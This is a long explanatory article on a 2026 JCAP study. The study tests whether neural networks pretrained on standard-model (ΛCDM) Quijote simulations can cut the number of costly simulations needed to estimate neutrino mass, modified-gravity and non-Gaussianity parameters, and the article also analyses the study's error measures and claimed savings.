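# The June 2026 JCAP study on AI cosmology models and new physics

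## What is the study, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, by Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025), tests whether neural networks that have learned the standard model of cosmology can then measure physics outside it. The *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* (JCAP) published it in June 2026, some months after its first release. The researchers trained networks on simulated universes that obey the standard model, then retrained them on smaller sets of simulations with an added ingredient, such as neutrino mass or an altered law of gravity. In the most favorable comparison, the initial training reduced the number of these more computationally demanding simulations needed to reach a given overall accuracy by a factor of almost ten. In one setting, though, it made the networks worse at estimating the mass of neutrinos and how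 strongly matter clumps together. All the tests used simulations rather than observations of the real universe.

### Authors and publication history

Veena Krishnaraj, the first author, was an undergraduate at Princeton University. The other authors, Adrian Bayer, Christian Kragh Jespersen and Peter Melchior, work at Princeton, and Bayer also works at the Flatiron Institute, a research center in New York. The four posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in October 2025. It then went to Machine Learning and the Physical Sciences, a workshop held in San Diego on December 6, 2025 as part of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The workshop's page lists it as paper 142 (ML4PS, 2025).

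The journal version has the reference JCAP06(2026)026 and the doi 10.1088/1475-7516/2026/06/026. Tech Times' *Transfer Learning Slashes Cosmology AI Costs* (2026) dates it to Wednesday, June 10, 2026, the same day as the press release. The release names JCAP in its text, but its last line names JSTAT, a journal of statistical mechanics. This is almost certainly a mistake, because SISSA Medialab, which helps publish both journals, lists the release and the news coverage under JCAP.

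The journal article probably goes a little further than the 2025 text. According to ScienceBlog's *To Find New Physics, an AI First Has to Forget the Old* (2026), the authors removed the smallest scales from the data as a check. The 2025 text has no such check.

### The standard model and its five parameters

Cosmologists call their standard model ΛCDM, after its two largest ingredients. Λ (lambda) is the cosmological constant, a dark energy whose density stays the same as space expands. CDM is cold dark matter, which is slow-moving, invisible and known only through its gravity. Ordinary matter makes up the small remainder, and general relativity governs how everything moves. *The Quijote Simulations* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) puts dark energy at roughly 70% of the total. That paper introduced the collection of simulated universes that the JCAP study uses as data.

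ΛCDM does not predict the values of its parameters, so cosmologists have to measure them. The study concerns five of these parameters. The right-hand column gives their values in Quijote's reference universe, which are close to those of the real universe.

| Parameter | What it measures | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Ωm | The share of today's energy density that is matter of any kind | 0.3175 |
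| Ωb | The share that is ordinary matter | 0.049 |
| h | The present expansion rate, in units of 100 kilometers per second per megaparsec | 0.6711 |
| ns | How the strength of the earliest density ripples varies with their size (at exactly 1, no size is favored) | 0.9624 |
| σ8 | How strongly matter clumps: the typical fractional variation in density among spheres of radius 8 megaparsecs divided by h | 0.834 |

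A megaparsec is about 3.26 million light-years, so the spheres used to define σ8 have a radius of about 39 million light-years. Analyses of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, usually fit a sixth parameter for how much that light scattered on its way to Earth. This parameter doesn't affect simulations of matter.

### The three extensions

A beyond-ΛCDM model adds something to this list. Krishnaraj and colleagues tried three kinds of addition, some much more speculative than others.

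Physicists already know that neutrinos have mass, although the ΛCDM simulations in the study treat them as massless. Neutrinos are very light particles that rarely interact with anything. They change from one type to another in flight, and experiments on these oscillations have measured two nonzero gaps between the neutrino masses. At least two of the three masses must therefore be above zero, as Massara, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues explain in *Using the Marked Power Spectrum to Detect the Signature of Neutrinos* (2020). The sum of the three masses, written Mν, is still unknown. It must exceed 0.06 electronvolts if one neutrino is heavy and two are light, or 0.1 electronvolts if two are heavy and one is light. (An electron has a mass of 511,000 electronvolts.) Measuring Mν would supply a missing number without overturning a theory, so it is "new physics" only in a loose sense.

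Even such small masses affect the structure of the universe because neutrinos are so abundant. They move too fast to settle into small clumps of matter, which weakens clustering on small scales, much as a lower σ8 would.

A bolder proposal is to alter general relativity, which physicists can derive from a single expression called the Einstein–Hilbert action. That expression contains R, a measure of spacetime's curvature, and an f(R) theory adds some function of R to it. The added term is equivalent to an extra field, which produces an extra attractive force. Quijote uses a version that Wayne Hu and Ignacy Sawicki proposed in 2007. They designed it so that the force fades in places like the solar system, where precise measurements have almost ruled it out. The parameter fR0 is the slope of the added function at today's average curvature, and the further it is from zero, the more gravity departs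 from general relativity. The neutrinos in the altered-gravity simulations also have mass, so a network has to estimate fR0 and the neutrino mass together.

Primordial non-Gaussianity has to do with how the universe began. Galaxies grew out of slight differences in density in the early universe, and in the simplest accounts those differences formed a Gaussian pattern, in which ripples of different sizes are independent of one another. The parameter fNL measures a departure from that pattern, and the departure can take several shapes. For the local shape, cosmologists write the early gravitational potential Φ at each point as

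Φ = φ + fNL (φ² − ⟨φ²⟩),

where φ is a Gaussian field and the angle brackets denote its average over space. With fNL at zero, only the Gaussian part remains. In the equilateral shape, the departure is strongest among triplets of ripples that have similar wavelengths. Theories of inflation, the burst of rapid expansion that most cosmologists place in the first fraction of a second, differ in the shape and size they predict, so a firm detection would rule many of them out.

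The study did not target evolving dark energy, which the news reports mention alongside these three. The neutrino simulations do vary the behavior of dark energy, but the authors used only a single moment of cosmic time, and Krishnaraj and colleagues point out that one such snapshot is not enough to determine that behavior.

### The power spectrum and the marked power spectrum

A standard-size Quijote simulation follows 512³ dark matter particles, about 134 million, through cosmic history. The networks in the study receive a short summary of the resulting map instead of the map itself, and the choice of summary matters as much as the choice of new physics.

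The usual summary is the power spectrum. To compute it, one first expresses the density at each point as a fractional excess over the mean,

δ(x) = ρ(x)/ρ̄ − 1,

and then breaks the map of δ into waves of different lengths, much as one can break a sound into pure tones. The power spectrum P(k) is the average squared strength of the waves with wavenumber k. Large k means short waves, and so small structures. The study records P(k) at 79 values of k, and those 79 numbers are all that a network has to go on.

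Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues note that the power spectrum, P(k), completely describes a Gaussian pattern, and that the universe is close to Gaussian at early times and on very large scales. Gravity then moves matter out of the emptier regions and into filaments and clusters. This links waves of different lengths and shifts some of the information about the cosmological parameters into features of the map that P(k) does not capture. The densest objects also dominate P(k), which makes it less useful for measuring the mass of neutrinos. Neutrinos spread more evenly than dark matter, so their share of the contents is greatest in the voids, the vast underdense regions between the filaments.

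The marked power spectrum is a way to give the voids more say. Before computing the spectrum, one multiplies each point of the map by a weight, the mark. Massara and colleagues use

m(x) = [(1 + δs) / (1 + δs + δR(x))]^p,

where δR(x) is the fractional excess of density after smoothing the map over a sphere of radius R, and δs and p are constants that the analyst chooses. They tried 125 combinations. Leaving aside the smallest smoothing radius, where the resolution of the simulations might mislead, the best one for neutrino mass had R at 10 megaparsecs divided by h, p at 2 and δs at 0.25. With those settings a point at the mean density gets a weight of exactly 1. A point in a void with a fifth of the mean density gets about 7.7, and a point in a region five times denser than the mean gets about 0.06. The void point therefore counts some 136 times as much as the dense one. Because the weight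 itself depends on the surrounding density, the resulting spectrum also picks up some of the information that gravity had moved out of P(k).

The marked power spectrum can measure Mν much more precisely than the ordinary one. Massara and colleagues calculated the smallest error on Mν that each summary could in principle allow, given one simulated box. For a map of all matter, including neutrinos, the error was about 0.8 electronvolts with the ordinary power spectrum and 0.017 with the marked one, which is 47 times smaller. For a map of only the dark and ordinary matter, it was 2.8 times smaller. The second comparison is more relevant to galaxy surveys, because galaxies trace the dark and ordinary matter. Maps of all the matter have to come from gravitational lensing, the bending of light by mass, which shows the matter only in projection. Massara and colleagues also expect the complications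 of real galaxies to reduce the gains. In a simulation, however, the full matter map is available, so the marked power spectrum is far more sensitive to neutrino mass. With this more sensitive summary, the pretrained networks in the JCAP study did worse on Mν and σ8.

### Inference from simulations, and what it costs

Cosmologists traditionally use a likelihood to turn a summary into parameter values. A likelihood is a formula for how probable the observed data would be under each choice of parameters. Cosmologists can write a good one for large scales, but often can't for small scales, where gravity has made the distribution of matter more complex.

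Simulation-based inference uses simulations in place of the missing formula. The analyst picks a set of parameter values, simulates a universe with them and computes its summary, then repeats this thousands of times with different values. The analyst then trains a neural network on these pairs of parameters and summaries, so that it can estimate the parameters behind a summary it has not seen before. Cosmologists have already used this approach to estimate ΛCDM parameters from surveys of real galaxies. Many applications return a full range of plausible values with their probabilities, but the networks in the JCAP study return a single best estimate for each parameter. The study measures their accuracy by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value.

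All of this depends on having enough simulations. The original Quijote collection contains 44,100, and Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues report that running them took more than 35 million core hours. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour. The simulations took an average of roughly 800 core hours each, and a single core would have needed about 4,000 years to run them all. Even so, their resolution is modest, and the standard runs can pick out only the more massive clumps of dark matter, those above about 30 trillion times the mass of the Sun. The team did not have enough computing time to run the whole set at higher resolution.

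Beyond-ΛCDM simulations tend to need even more computing than ΛCDM ones. A universe with massive neutrinos needs a second set of particles, another 512³ in the standard runs, which doubles the number to track. The neutrino particles also have large random speeds, so many of them cross the whole simulated box several times, and this blurs their small-scale clustering into noise, though newer methods reduce it. Under f(R) gravity, the program has to solve an additional equation for the extra field repeatedly as the universe evolves. Primordial non-Gaussianity changes only the starting conditions, so each run takes about as much computing as a ΛCDM run of the same size, but studying it still requires a new collection of simulations. Every added parameter also widens the range of possible universes that the training set has to cover.

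ΛCDM simulations, by contrast, already exist in large numbers because survey teams need them for other work, so ScienceBlog describes training on them as close to free. If a network could learn most of what it needs from them, it would need the more computationally demanding simulations only to learn the rest.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and transfer learning

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights. Training normally starts from random weights. For each example, the program compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this through the whole training set many times. A network trained from random weights on beyond-ΛCDM simulations has to learn everything from them, including much that is also true of ΛCDM universes, such as how the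 total amount of matter affects the power spectrum.

The alternative is transfer learning, which reuses what a network learned on one task for another. In pretraining, the network trains on the plentiful ΛCDM simulations. In fine-tuning, it continues training from the resulting weights on the small beyond-ΛCDM set, usually in smaller steps to avoid erasing what it has learned. Bayer compares this to reading a basic book on a subject before moving on to a really complicated one.

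A foundation model is a model that can serve as the starting point for many tasks. Large language models are a familiar example. Their developers pretrain them on an enormous body of text and then adapt them to particular uses. Krishnaraj and colleagues borrow the term and describe their study as a probe of whether ΛCDM could serve as a foundation model for cosmology. The idea is ambitious, but the networks are small, with at most three hidden layers between input and output.

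Several groups had already used transfer learning in cosmology in 2025 to go from quick, approximate simulations to slow, precise ones, but the physics stayed the same. The pretrained network could be imprecise about the new data, but what it had learned about the meaning of each parameter was still correct. Going from ΛCDM to a universe with heavier neutrinos or different gravity is riskier, because a feature of the data that had one cause in pretraining may have two in fine-tuning.

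Machine-learning researchers already used the term negative transfer for cases where a pretrained network does worse on its new task than one that started from random weights. Krishnaraj and colleagues would expect this in two circumstances. The first is when the new task involves physics that the pretraining data did not contain, as in every extension they tested. The second is when there is a strong degeneracy, meaning that two parameters change the data in nearly the same way, as neutrino mass and σ8 do.

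## How was the test built?

To look for both benefit and harm, Krishnaraj and colleagues needed one large set of ΛCDM universes and several smaller sets with new physics, all made in much the same way. The Quijote simulations included both. Their creators wanted to provide enough data for machine learning, and have since expanded the collection from 44,100 runs to more than 82,000, according to its website.

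### The simulated universes

Each run in the study follows 512³ dark matter particles in a cube with sides of 1,000 megaparsecs/h (Mpc/h), or about 4.9 billion light-years in the reference universe. Spread out evenly, the particles would be about 2 Mpc/h apart. A particle that leaves through one face of the cube re-enters through the opposite face, so the simulated universe has no edges. The Gadget-III program starts when distances were 1/128 of what they are today and calculates how gravity moves the particles as space expands.

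Every run also starts from its own random pattern of ripples, so two universes with identical parameters have slightly different power spectra. A network has to learn to distinguish differences caused by the parameters from those due to chance.

For pretraining, the authors used a set of 32,768 ΛCDM runs. According to the Quijote simulations' *Big Sobol Sequence* page, the set's creators chose the parameter values with a Sobol sequence. This is a fixed recipe for spreading points evenly through a space, without the gaps and clusters that random choice would leave. A grid with eight values for each of the five parameters would have the same number of points (8⁵ = 32,768).

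The fine-tuning sets are much smaller. The f(R) runs also follow a Sobol sequence. For the neutrino and fNL runs, the Quijote team used Latin hypercubes, which divide each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and use each slice once. The table gives the ranges from the 2025 version of the study, with a single number where all the runs share a value. The Quijote simulations' *Latin-hypercubes* page lists the same ranges for the neutrino and fNL sets.

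| | ΛCDM | Neutrinos | f(R) with neutrinos | Equilateral fNL | Local fNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 32,768 | 2,000 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left for training | about 22,900 | 1,400 | about 1,430 | 700 | 700 |
| Ωm | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3175 |
| Ωb | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| h | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.6711 |
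| ns | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9624 |
| σ8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.834 |
| Mν (electronvolts) | 0 | 0.01 to 1.0 | 0.01 to 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| fR0 | 0 | 0 | −0.0003 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | −600 to 600 | −300 to 300 |

The second row follows from how the study split each set of runs, with 70% for training the networks, 15% for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 15% for the final test. For pretraining, the 70% share is about 22,900 runs. The study used pretraining sets of 2,000 to 22,000 runs.

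The researchers also varied the number of fine-tuning runs, using as few as 50 in one neutrino test, but kept the validation and test sets at full size. A neutrino network trained on 100 runs therefore had another 300 for validation. The baseline had the same validation runs, so the comparison is fair, but a team that could run only 100 simulations in total would get worse results than the plots show.

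Even the full training sets are sparse. The neutrino runs vary seven parameters: the six in the table and w, which describes the behavior of dark energy. A grid with only three values per parameter would need 2,187 runs, but the training set has 1,400.

Only the local fNL set keeps all five ΛCDM parameters fixed. A network can learn those five values from a few examples, so pretraining helps little. Krishnaraj and colleagues included the set to see what happens when the ΛCDM parameters have different ranges in pretraining and fine-tuning.

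### Other differences between the sets

The sets differ in how the simulations were set up and run, as well as in their physics. Before each simulation starts, a program shifts the particles slightly from an even arrangement to create the first ripples. The Quijote team calculated these shifts with second-order perturbation theory for the ΛCDM and fNL runs. For the neutrino runs, they used the Zel'dovich approximation, a simpler method that leaves out a correction for how the ripples affect one another. *Probing massive neutrinos and modified gravity with redshift-space morphologies and anisotropies* (2024), which analyzes the same family of simulations, reports the same methods and adds that the f(R) runs also used the simpler one. The ΛCDM pretraining runs also calculated gravitational forces a little more precisely than other Quijote runs.

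Pretraining on ΛCDM and then training on simulations with neutrinos or f(R) gravity therefore changes both the physics and the numerical method, a switch that doesn't occur when a network is trained from scratch. The change in method probably has little effect, because the simulations start so early, and it would most likely make pretraining look less effective. The 2025 version of the study doesn't test for this effect. It could be tested by pretraining on ΛCDM runs that start from the Zel'dovich approximation.

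The f(R) runs also need a modified program, MG-Gadget. *Towards unveiling the large-scale nature of gravity with the wavelet scattering transform* (2024) explains that these runs need a lot of computing because the effect that weakens the extra force in dense places also makes the extra field's equation highly nonlinear.

The extra force also means that σ8 can refer either to the amount of clumping in the altered-gravity universe or to the amount that the same starting ripples would have produced under general relativity. The documentation of the Quijote simulations recommends the first definition over the second, and a different parameter, which describes the strength of the starting ripples, over both. Krishnaraj and colleagues chose the second definition so that σ8 would mean the same thing in pretraining and fine-tuning. Their f(R) networks therefore have to estimate how clumpy the universe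 would have been without the extra force.

In the neutrino set, w varies from −1.3 to −0.7. In early tests the networks learned nothing useful about it, and including it seemed to make the other estimates worse, so the authors left it out.

### From the power spectrum to the parameters

In the 2025 version, the input to a network is a list of 79 values of P(k), at equally spaced k from 0.0089 to 0.5 in units of h per megaparsec. Some of the neutrino tests use the marked power spectrum instead. A wave's length is 2π/k, so the list covers waves from about 700 down to about 13 megaparsecs divided by h. Because the steps are equal in k, about four fifths of the values are for waves shorter than 63 megaparsecs divided by h. Much of the effect of neutrinos appears at the short end of this range.

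The short waves are also less subject to chance, because many more of them fit in the cube. For a Gaussian pattern, the random variation in P(k), as a fraction of its value, is

1/√N,

where N is the number of independent waves that go into the average. The first of the 79 numbers averages only 13 independent waves, so it varies by about 28% from one simulation to the next, even if the parameters stay the same. The last averages about 40,000 and would vary by about 0.5%. Gravity links the short waves to one another, so the true variation at that end is somewhat larger.

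The networks receive cleaner data than a telescope could record. Their input is the spectrum of the simulated matter itself, with every particle in its true position, at a single moment in cosmic time. Real surveys mostly observe galaxies, and their data have noise and gaps in sky coverage. Lee (2026), in *AI Learned How the Universe Works*, reports that Bayer and his colleagues plan to add such complications next, including uncertainty about how galaxies form.

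The output is one number per parameter, on a scale from 0 to 1. To put a parameter θ on this scale, the authors use its range in the simulations:

y = (θ − θmin) / (θmax − θmin).

The reference value of σ8, 0.834, is rescaled to (0.834 − 0.6)/0.4, or about 0.59. Rescaling prevents a parameter with large values, such as fNL, from dominating the training. The authors use the wider ΛCDM range for Ωb throughout, so that a given output corresponds to the same value in both stages.

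The network has up to three hidden layers between input and output, each with 4 to 500 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. It passes on a positive result unchanged but multiplies a negative one by 0.2 first. Without a nonlinear step like this, the stack of layers could do no more than a single weighted sum. A sigmoid function then maps each output to the range from 0 to 1. The largest network allowed has about 540,000 weights, which is tiny by current AI standards but a lot for a training set of a few hundred spectra.

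### Training and tuning

The program adjusts the network's weights after every batch of 32 simulations to reduce the MSE between the outputs and the true parameters on their 0-to-1 scales. Training stops when the validation error has not improved by more than a millionth for 50 passes through the training data, or after 1,000 passes. Stopping early matters with small training sets because a network with many weights can otherwise memorize its examples, including their random variation, and do badly on new ones.

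How well a network learns also depends on settings that the researcher has to choose in advance. The authors used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings by trial and error, and ran 100 trials. Optuna concentrates on the kinds of settings that have worked best so far and cuts off unpromising trials. It chose

- the number of hidden layers and of units in each,
- the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each adjustment,
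- the weight decay, a steady pull of all the weights toward zero, and
- the dropout, the share of units that the program switches off at random during training.

The last two discourage memorizing.

In pretraining, Optuna could choose a learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.1. For fine-tuning, the authors lowered the range to between 0.000001 and 0.001.

Each point in the plots is the median test error of the ten best networks, and the error bars run from the 16th to the 84th percentile of those ten. The bars therefore show how much well-tuned networks differ from one another, but not necessarily how much the result depends on which 50 or 100 simulations were in the training set. The paper does not report repeating the tests with different selections. The selection could matter with so few simulations, which is a reason for some caution about small gaps between the curves at the left of the plots.

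### Three designs and a baseline

A network pretrained on ΛCDM has five outputs, but it needs six for a universe with massive neutrinos and seven for one that also has f(R) gravity. The study compared three ways to accommodate the new parameters.

The study's main design uses dummy nodes, which are extra outputs that the network has from the start. In pretraining, the MSE covers only the five ΛCDM parameters, so the dummy nodes' outputs don't affect it. In fine-tuning, the researchers assign each dummy node to a new parameter, include it in the MSE and continue to train the whole network.

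The second design has no dummy nodes. The researchers pretrain a network with five outputs, then add the missing ones with random weights and again fine-tune everything. In theory, this is almost the same as the main design. A dummy node does not affect the MSE in pretraining, so it should not affect what the hidden layers learn. Its own weights also start out random, and only weight decay changes them in pretraining. The clear advantage the researchers found for dummy nodes is therefore surprising.

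In the third design, the pretrained part stays frozen. The authors limit the last hidden layer to 10 units, which worked best of the sizes they tried, and pretrain the network on ΛCDM. They then run each beyond-ΛCDM spectrum through it and keep that layer's 10 outputs. A new network, the head, learns to estimate all the parameters from those outputs. The head can combine them in any way, but it doesn't receive the original 79 numbers. If pretraining discarded a feature because it didn't help estimate the five ΛCDM parameters, the head can't recover it.

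The abstract says that "bottleneck structures" perform best, referring to the dummy nodes. The phrase is confusing because a bottleneck is usually a narrow layer that forces a network to compress its input, and the frozen design, which has such a layer, did worst. The NeurIPS listing for Krishnaraj and colleagues has a milder version of the sentence, which says only that bottleneck structures increase performance.

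The baseline is a network that starts from random weights and trains only on beyond-ΛCDM simulations. To measure whether pretraining helped or hurt, the researchers compared the baseline's error with that of a pretrained network given the same number of these simulations. They report results for all three designs only for the neutrino simulations, once with each kind of power spectrum. For f(R) gravity and fNL, they compared only dummy nodes with the baseline, using the ordinary power spectrum.

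### How to read the errors

An MSE means little without something to compare it with. A useful reference is the score of a network that has learned nothing about a parameter. Its best strategy is to give the middle of the range every time. If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the MSE is then

∫₀¹ (y − ½)² dy = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

If a parameter is spread uniformly over a range of width L, always guessing the midpoint gives a mean squared error (MSE) of L²/12, or 1/12 for a range of width 1. A network trained on MSE tends toward this guess when the data contain no information about the parameter, because no other constant guess has a lower average squared error. The network can do worse than 1/12 if it has memorized random variation in its training set.

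The plots for single parameters in the 2025 version appear to use ordinary units instead of the 0-to-1 scale. This hardly matters for neutrino mass, since the range is 0.99 electronvolts wide and guessing gives an MSE of 0.082. The square root of the MSE gives a typical error in electronvolts, which is about 0.29 for guessing and about 0.2 for an MSE of 0.04. So halving the MSE reduces the typical error by only about 30%. An error of 0.2 electronvolts is also more than three times the smallest total mass that the oscillation experiments allow.

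The plotted numbers for the other parameters are hard to interpret without this conversion. The table compares the guessing scores with the approximate range of plotted errors for the baseline and dummy-node networks combined.

| Parameter and summary | MSE from guessing | Plotted MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Mν, power spectrum | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.085 |
| Mν, marked power spectrum | 0.082 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
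| σ8 in the neutrino runs, either summary | 0.013 | 0.0002 to 0.002 |
| fR0, power spectrum | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 to 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Equilateral fNL, power spectrum | 120,000 | 90,000 to 130,000 |
| Local fNL, power spectrum | 30,000 | 1,500 to 4,500 |

With the ordinary power spectrum, the networks learned little about neutrino mass and equilateral fNL, and almost nothing about fR0, whether or not they were pretrained. Pretraining could hardly have made these estimates much worse, so the lack of visible harm is only weak evidence that pretraining is safe. In this study, the networks learned a good deal about neutrino mass only from the marked power spectrum.

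The low errors for local fNL, an apparent exception, are due in large part to the fixed ΛCDM parameters. When nothing else varies, even a slight change in the power spectrum has to come from fNL or from chance. In the equilateral runs, Ωm, h, ns and σ8 also vary, so a network has to distinguish their effects from those of fNL.

The study's main measure is the total MSE, which combines all the parameters on their 0-to-1 scales. The paper does not define it further, but the plotted values fit a sum and are too large for an average. Guessing every parameter in the neutrino runs would give a total of about 0.45, slightly less than six twelfths because Ωb covers only part of its scale. The plotted totals for those runs fall from about 0.26 to 0.14 with the ordinary power spectrum, and from about 0.20 to 0.10 with the marked one. Totals for different kinds of new physics are not comparable because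 the number of varying parameters differs. For local fNL, where only one parameter varies, guessing would give 0.083.

The parameters that are hardest to estimate have the most influence on a sum like this. In the lowest total for the ordinary power spectrum, 0.14, Mν accounts for almost half and σ8 for about 1%. If the MSE on σ8 doubled from 0.0005 to 0.001, the total would rise by only 0.003, and a small improvement in h or ns would offset that. With the marked power spectrum, the total error fell after pretraining even though the estimates of σ8 and Mν got worse.

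## How many simulations did pretraining save, and for which quantities?

Pretraining saved the most simulations in the tests with massive neutrinos and the ordinary power spectrum. Krishnaraj and colleagues report that, in those tests, the pretrained network with dummy nodes needed almost ten times fewer beyond-ΛCDM simulations than the baseline to reach the same total error. They describe the saving as "up to an order of magnitude" in their 2025 conclusion, and the June 2026 press release gives it as more than a factor of ten. These figures all refer to the total error over six parameters. For neutrino mass alone, pretraining saved few simulations, if any.

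### Reading a saving off a curve

The plots show test error against the number of fine-tuning simulations, with separate curves for the baseline and pretrained networks. The saving at a given error level is the ratio of the simulation counts at which the two curves cross that level. If the pretrained network reaches that error with 100 simulations and the baseline with 1,000, the saving is a factor of ten.

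This factor depends heavily on how steep the curves are, and these are shallow. With the ordinary power spectrum, the total error in the neutrino tests falls only from about 0.26 to 0.14 as the number of simulations rises from about 50 to 1,400. If the baseline's error E follows a power law between those points, then

E(N) ∝ N^(−α), with α = ln(0.26/0.14) / ln(1400/50) ≈ 0.19,

and the saving is

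s = (E_baseline / E_pretrained)^(1/α),

where both errors are for the same number of simulations. A tenfold saving then means that the pretrained network's total error is about 35% lower. A reduction of just 10% would count as a saving of 1.8. These numbers are rough, since they come from the axes of the plots, but they help to explain an apparent conflict in the 2025 text. The main text reports a nearly tenfold saving, while an appendix describes the improvement in individual parameters as modest. On a shallow curve, both can be true.

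The difference between "almost" and "more than" ten is also small. Under the same power law, savings by factors of 9 and 11 correspond to errors that differ by about 4%. The higher figure may come from new results in the journal version or from rounding up in the press release.

The saving depends on the accuracy required. According to the appendix, the two approaches give similar results for individual parameters once the training set is large. The tenfold figure therefore applies to a team that has few simulations and can accept a moderate error. It also leaves out the roughly 300 validation runs that both networks used. In the example above, counting those runs would change the comparison from 100 against 1,000 to 400 against 1,300, only about a threefold saving. A real project could use a smaller validation set, but it would then choose its settings less reliably.

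These savings are for the design with dummy nodes. The design with frozen pretrained layers did about as well as the others with fewer than 100 fine-tuning simulations, but with more, its total error was higher than the baseline's.

### Results by extension

Pretraining lowered the total error for every extension except local fNL, but it clearly improved the estimate of the new parameter only for equilateral fNL.

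| Extension and summary | Total error | ΛCDM parameters | New parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos, power spectrum | Lower, with up to almost ten times fewer simulations | Some better when simulations were scarce; little or no gain for σ8 | Little or no gain for Mν |
| Neutrinos, marked power spectrum | Lower, but with no large advantage | Some better; σ8 worse with few simulations | Mν worse with few simulations |
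| f(R) with neutrinos, power spectrum | Lower, much as for neutrinos alone | Some better, mainly with few simulations; σ8 nearly the same | fR0 and Mν nearly the same |
| Equilateral fNL, power spectrum | Lower | Ωm, h and ns better; σ8 about the same | fNL better |
| Local fNL, power spectrum | About the same | Fixed in these simulations | fNL about the same |

Local fNL gained nothing because its simulations keep the ΛCDM parameters fixed.

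### Where the neutrino saving came from

If σ8 and Mν hardly improved, the lower total must come from the other four parameters. The single-parameter plots give a rough estimate of how much each could contribute. The table converts the highest and lowest plotted errors for the ordinary power spectrum to the 0-to-1 scale by dividing each MSE by the square of the parameter's range. The values cover the baseline and dummy-node networks together.

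| Parameter | Highest error | Lowest error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ωm | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Ωb | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| h | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ns | 0.056 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| σ8 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Mν | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| Sum | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The sums are close to the plotted totals of 0.26 and 0.14. About 70% of the difference comes from Ωb (the amount of ordinary matter), h (the expansion rate) and ns (the relative strength of ripples of different sizes). Estimates of Ωm have little room to improve, so most of the nearly tenfold saving must come from the same three parameters.

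Needing fewer simulations for these parameters is useful, but it is not the saving that matters most in a search for new physics. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues note that the cosmic microwave background already provides some of the tightest limits on cosmological parameters. A team that wanted to measure only the neutrino mass would need about as many neutrino simulations as without pretraining.

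More simulations of either kind would not have helped much with neutrino mass. The lowest plotted MSE for Mν, about 0.065, is only a fifth below the guessing level of 0.082, and the typical error is still 0.25 electronvolts. That is close to what the power spectrum can provide. Massara and colleagues calculated that one simulated box allows an error on Mν of about 0.8 electronvolts at best, which is much wider than the spread of the masses in the training set. If one treats both as Gaussian and combines them, the expected MSE is

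1 / (1/0.082 + 1/0.8²) ≈ 0.07,

or about what the networks achieved. Their calculation applies to one reference universe, so the match is only approximate. Still, it suggests that the limit lies in the summary and not in the number of simulations, which leaves pretraining almost nothing to save.

### Altered gravity and equilateral fNL

The f(R) results follow the same pattern. The total error runs from about 0.34 down to 0.22, and Krishnaraj and colleagues describe the gains as significant. At 0.22, fR0 and Mν each contribute about 0.07, together nearly two thirds of the total. Both are close to the guessing level of 0.083, with or without pretraining. All of the improvement comes from the other parameters, so the network became better at estimating ordinary cosmological parameters in a universe with altered gravity, but no better at measuring how gravity was altered. The authors attribute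 the lack of progress on fR0, Mν and σ8 to degeneracies among them.

The results for equilateral fNL are the best evidence that pretraining can help with a new parameter. The authors report that the pretrained networks consistently did better than the baseline on fNL, Ωm, h and ns. They attribute this to mild degeneracies, explaining that this kind of non-Gaussianity hardly changes how the other parameters affect the power spectrum, so what the network learned in pretraining stays correct.

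The gain on fNL is probably small, however. Even the best networks have a typical error of about 300, compared with 346 for guessing, on a range from −600 to 600. A degeneracy between fNL and σ8 may have limited the gains for both, according to the study. A test with a summary more sensitive to fNL would show whether the benefit lasts. In the neutrino tests, pretraining neither helped nor hurt the estimates of Mν with the first summary, but made them worse with a more sensitive one.

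### How much pretraining was enough

The nearly tenfold saving comes from networks pretrained on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations. The authors also tried 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, and found that 2,000 were enough for a benefit and 22,000 gave further improvement. They say this of all their examples, but it can't apply to local fNL, where pretraining didn't help however many simulations were used.

The result for pretraining on 2,000 simulations matters to teams without access to a very large collection. The original Quijote release included a standard-resolution set of 2,000 ΛCDM universes with varied parameters, so a team could have tried this approach with data from 2019. But the 2025 text gives no separate saving for the smaller pretraining sets, so the factor of ten may not hold for them.

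### What the savings are worth

If suitable ΛCDM simulations already exist, every beyond-ΛCDM run that a team can skip reduces the total computing needed. The reduction is largest for f(R) gravity. *Euclid preparation. Simulations and nonlinearities beyond ΛCDM* (2024), which compares simulation programs for the European space telescope Euclid, estimates that f(R) runs take about ten times as much computing as ΛCDM runs when the program solves the full equation for the extra field, as MG-Gadget does. The estimate is rough because the runs used different machines.

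According to *MG-NECOLA* (Orjuela-Quintana, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), a full f(R) run of the Quijote type takes around a million processor-seconds, or a few hundred core hours. Skipping 900 of these runs would save a few hundred thousand core hours, about 1% of what the original Quijote collection took. Cutting the number of runs by the same factor would save much more for simulations with higher resolution or larger volumes.

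The calculation changes if a team has to run the ΛCDM simulations as well. Pretraining then pays off only if

r × S > P,

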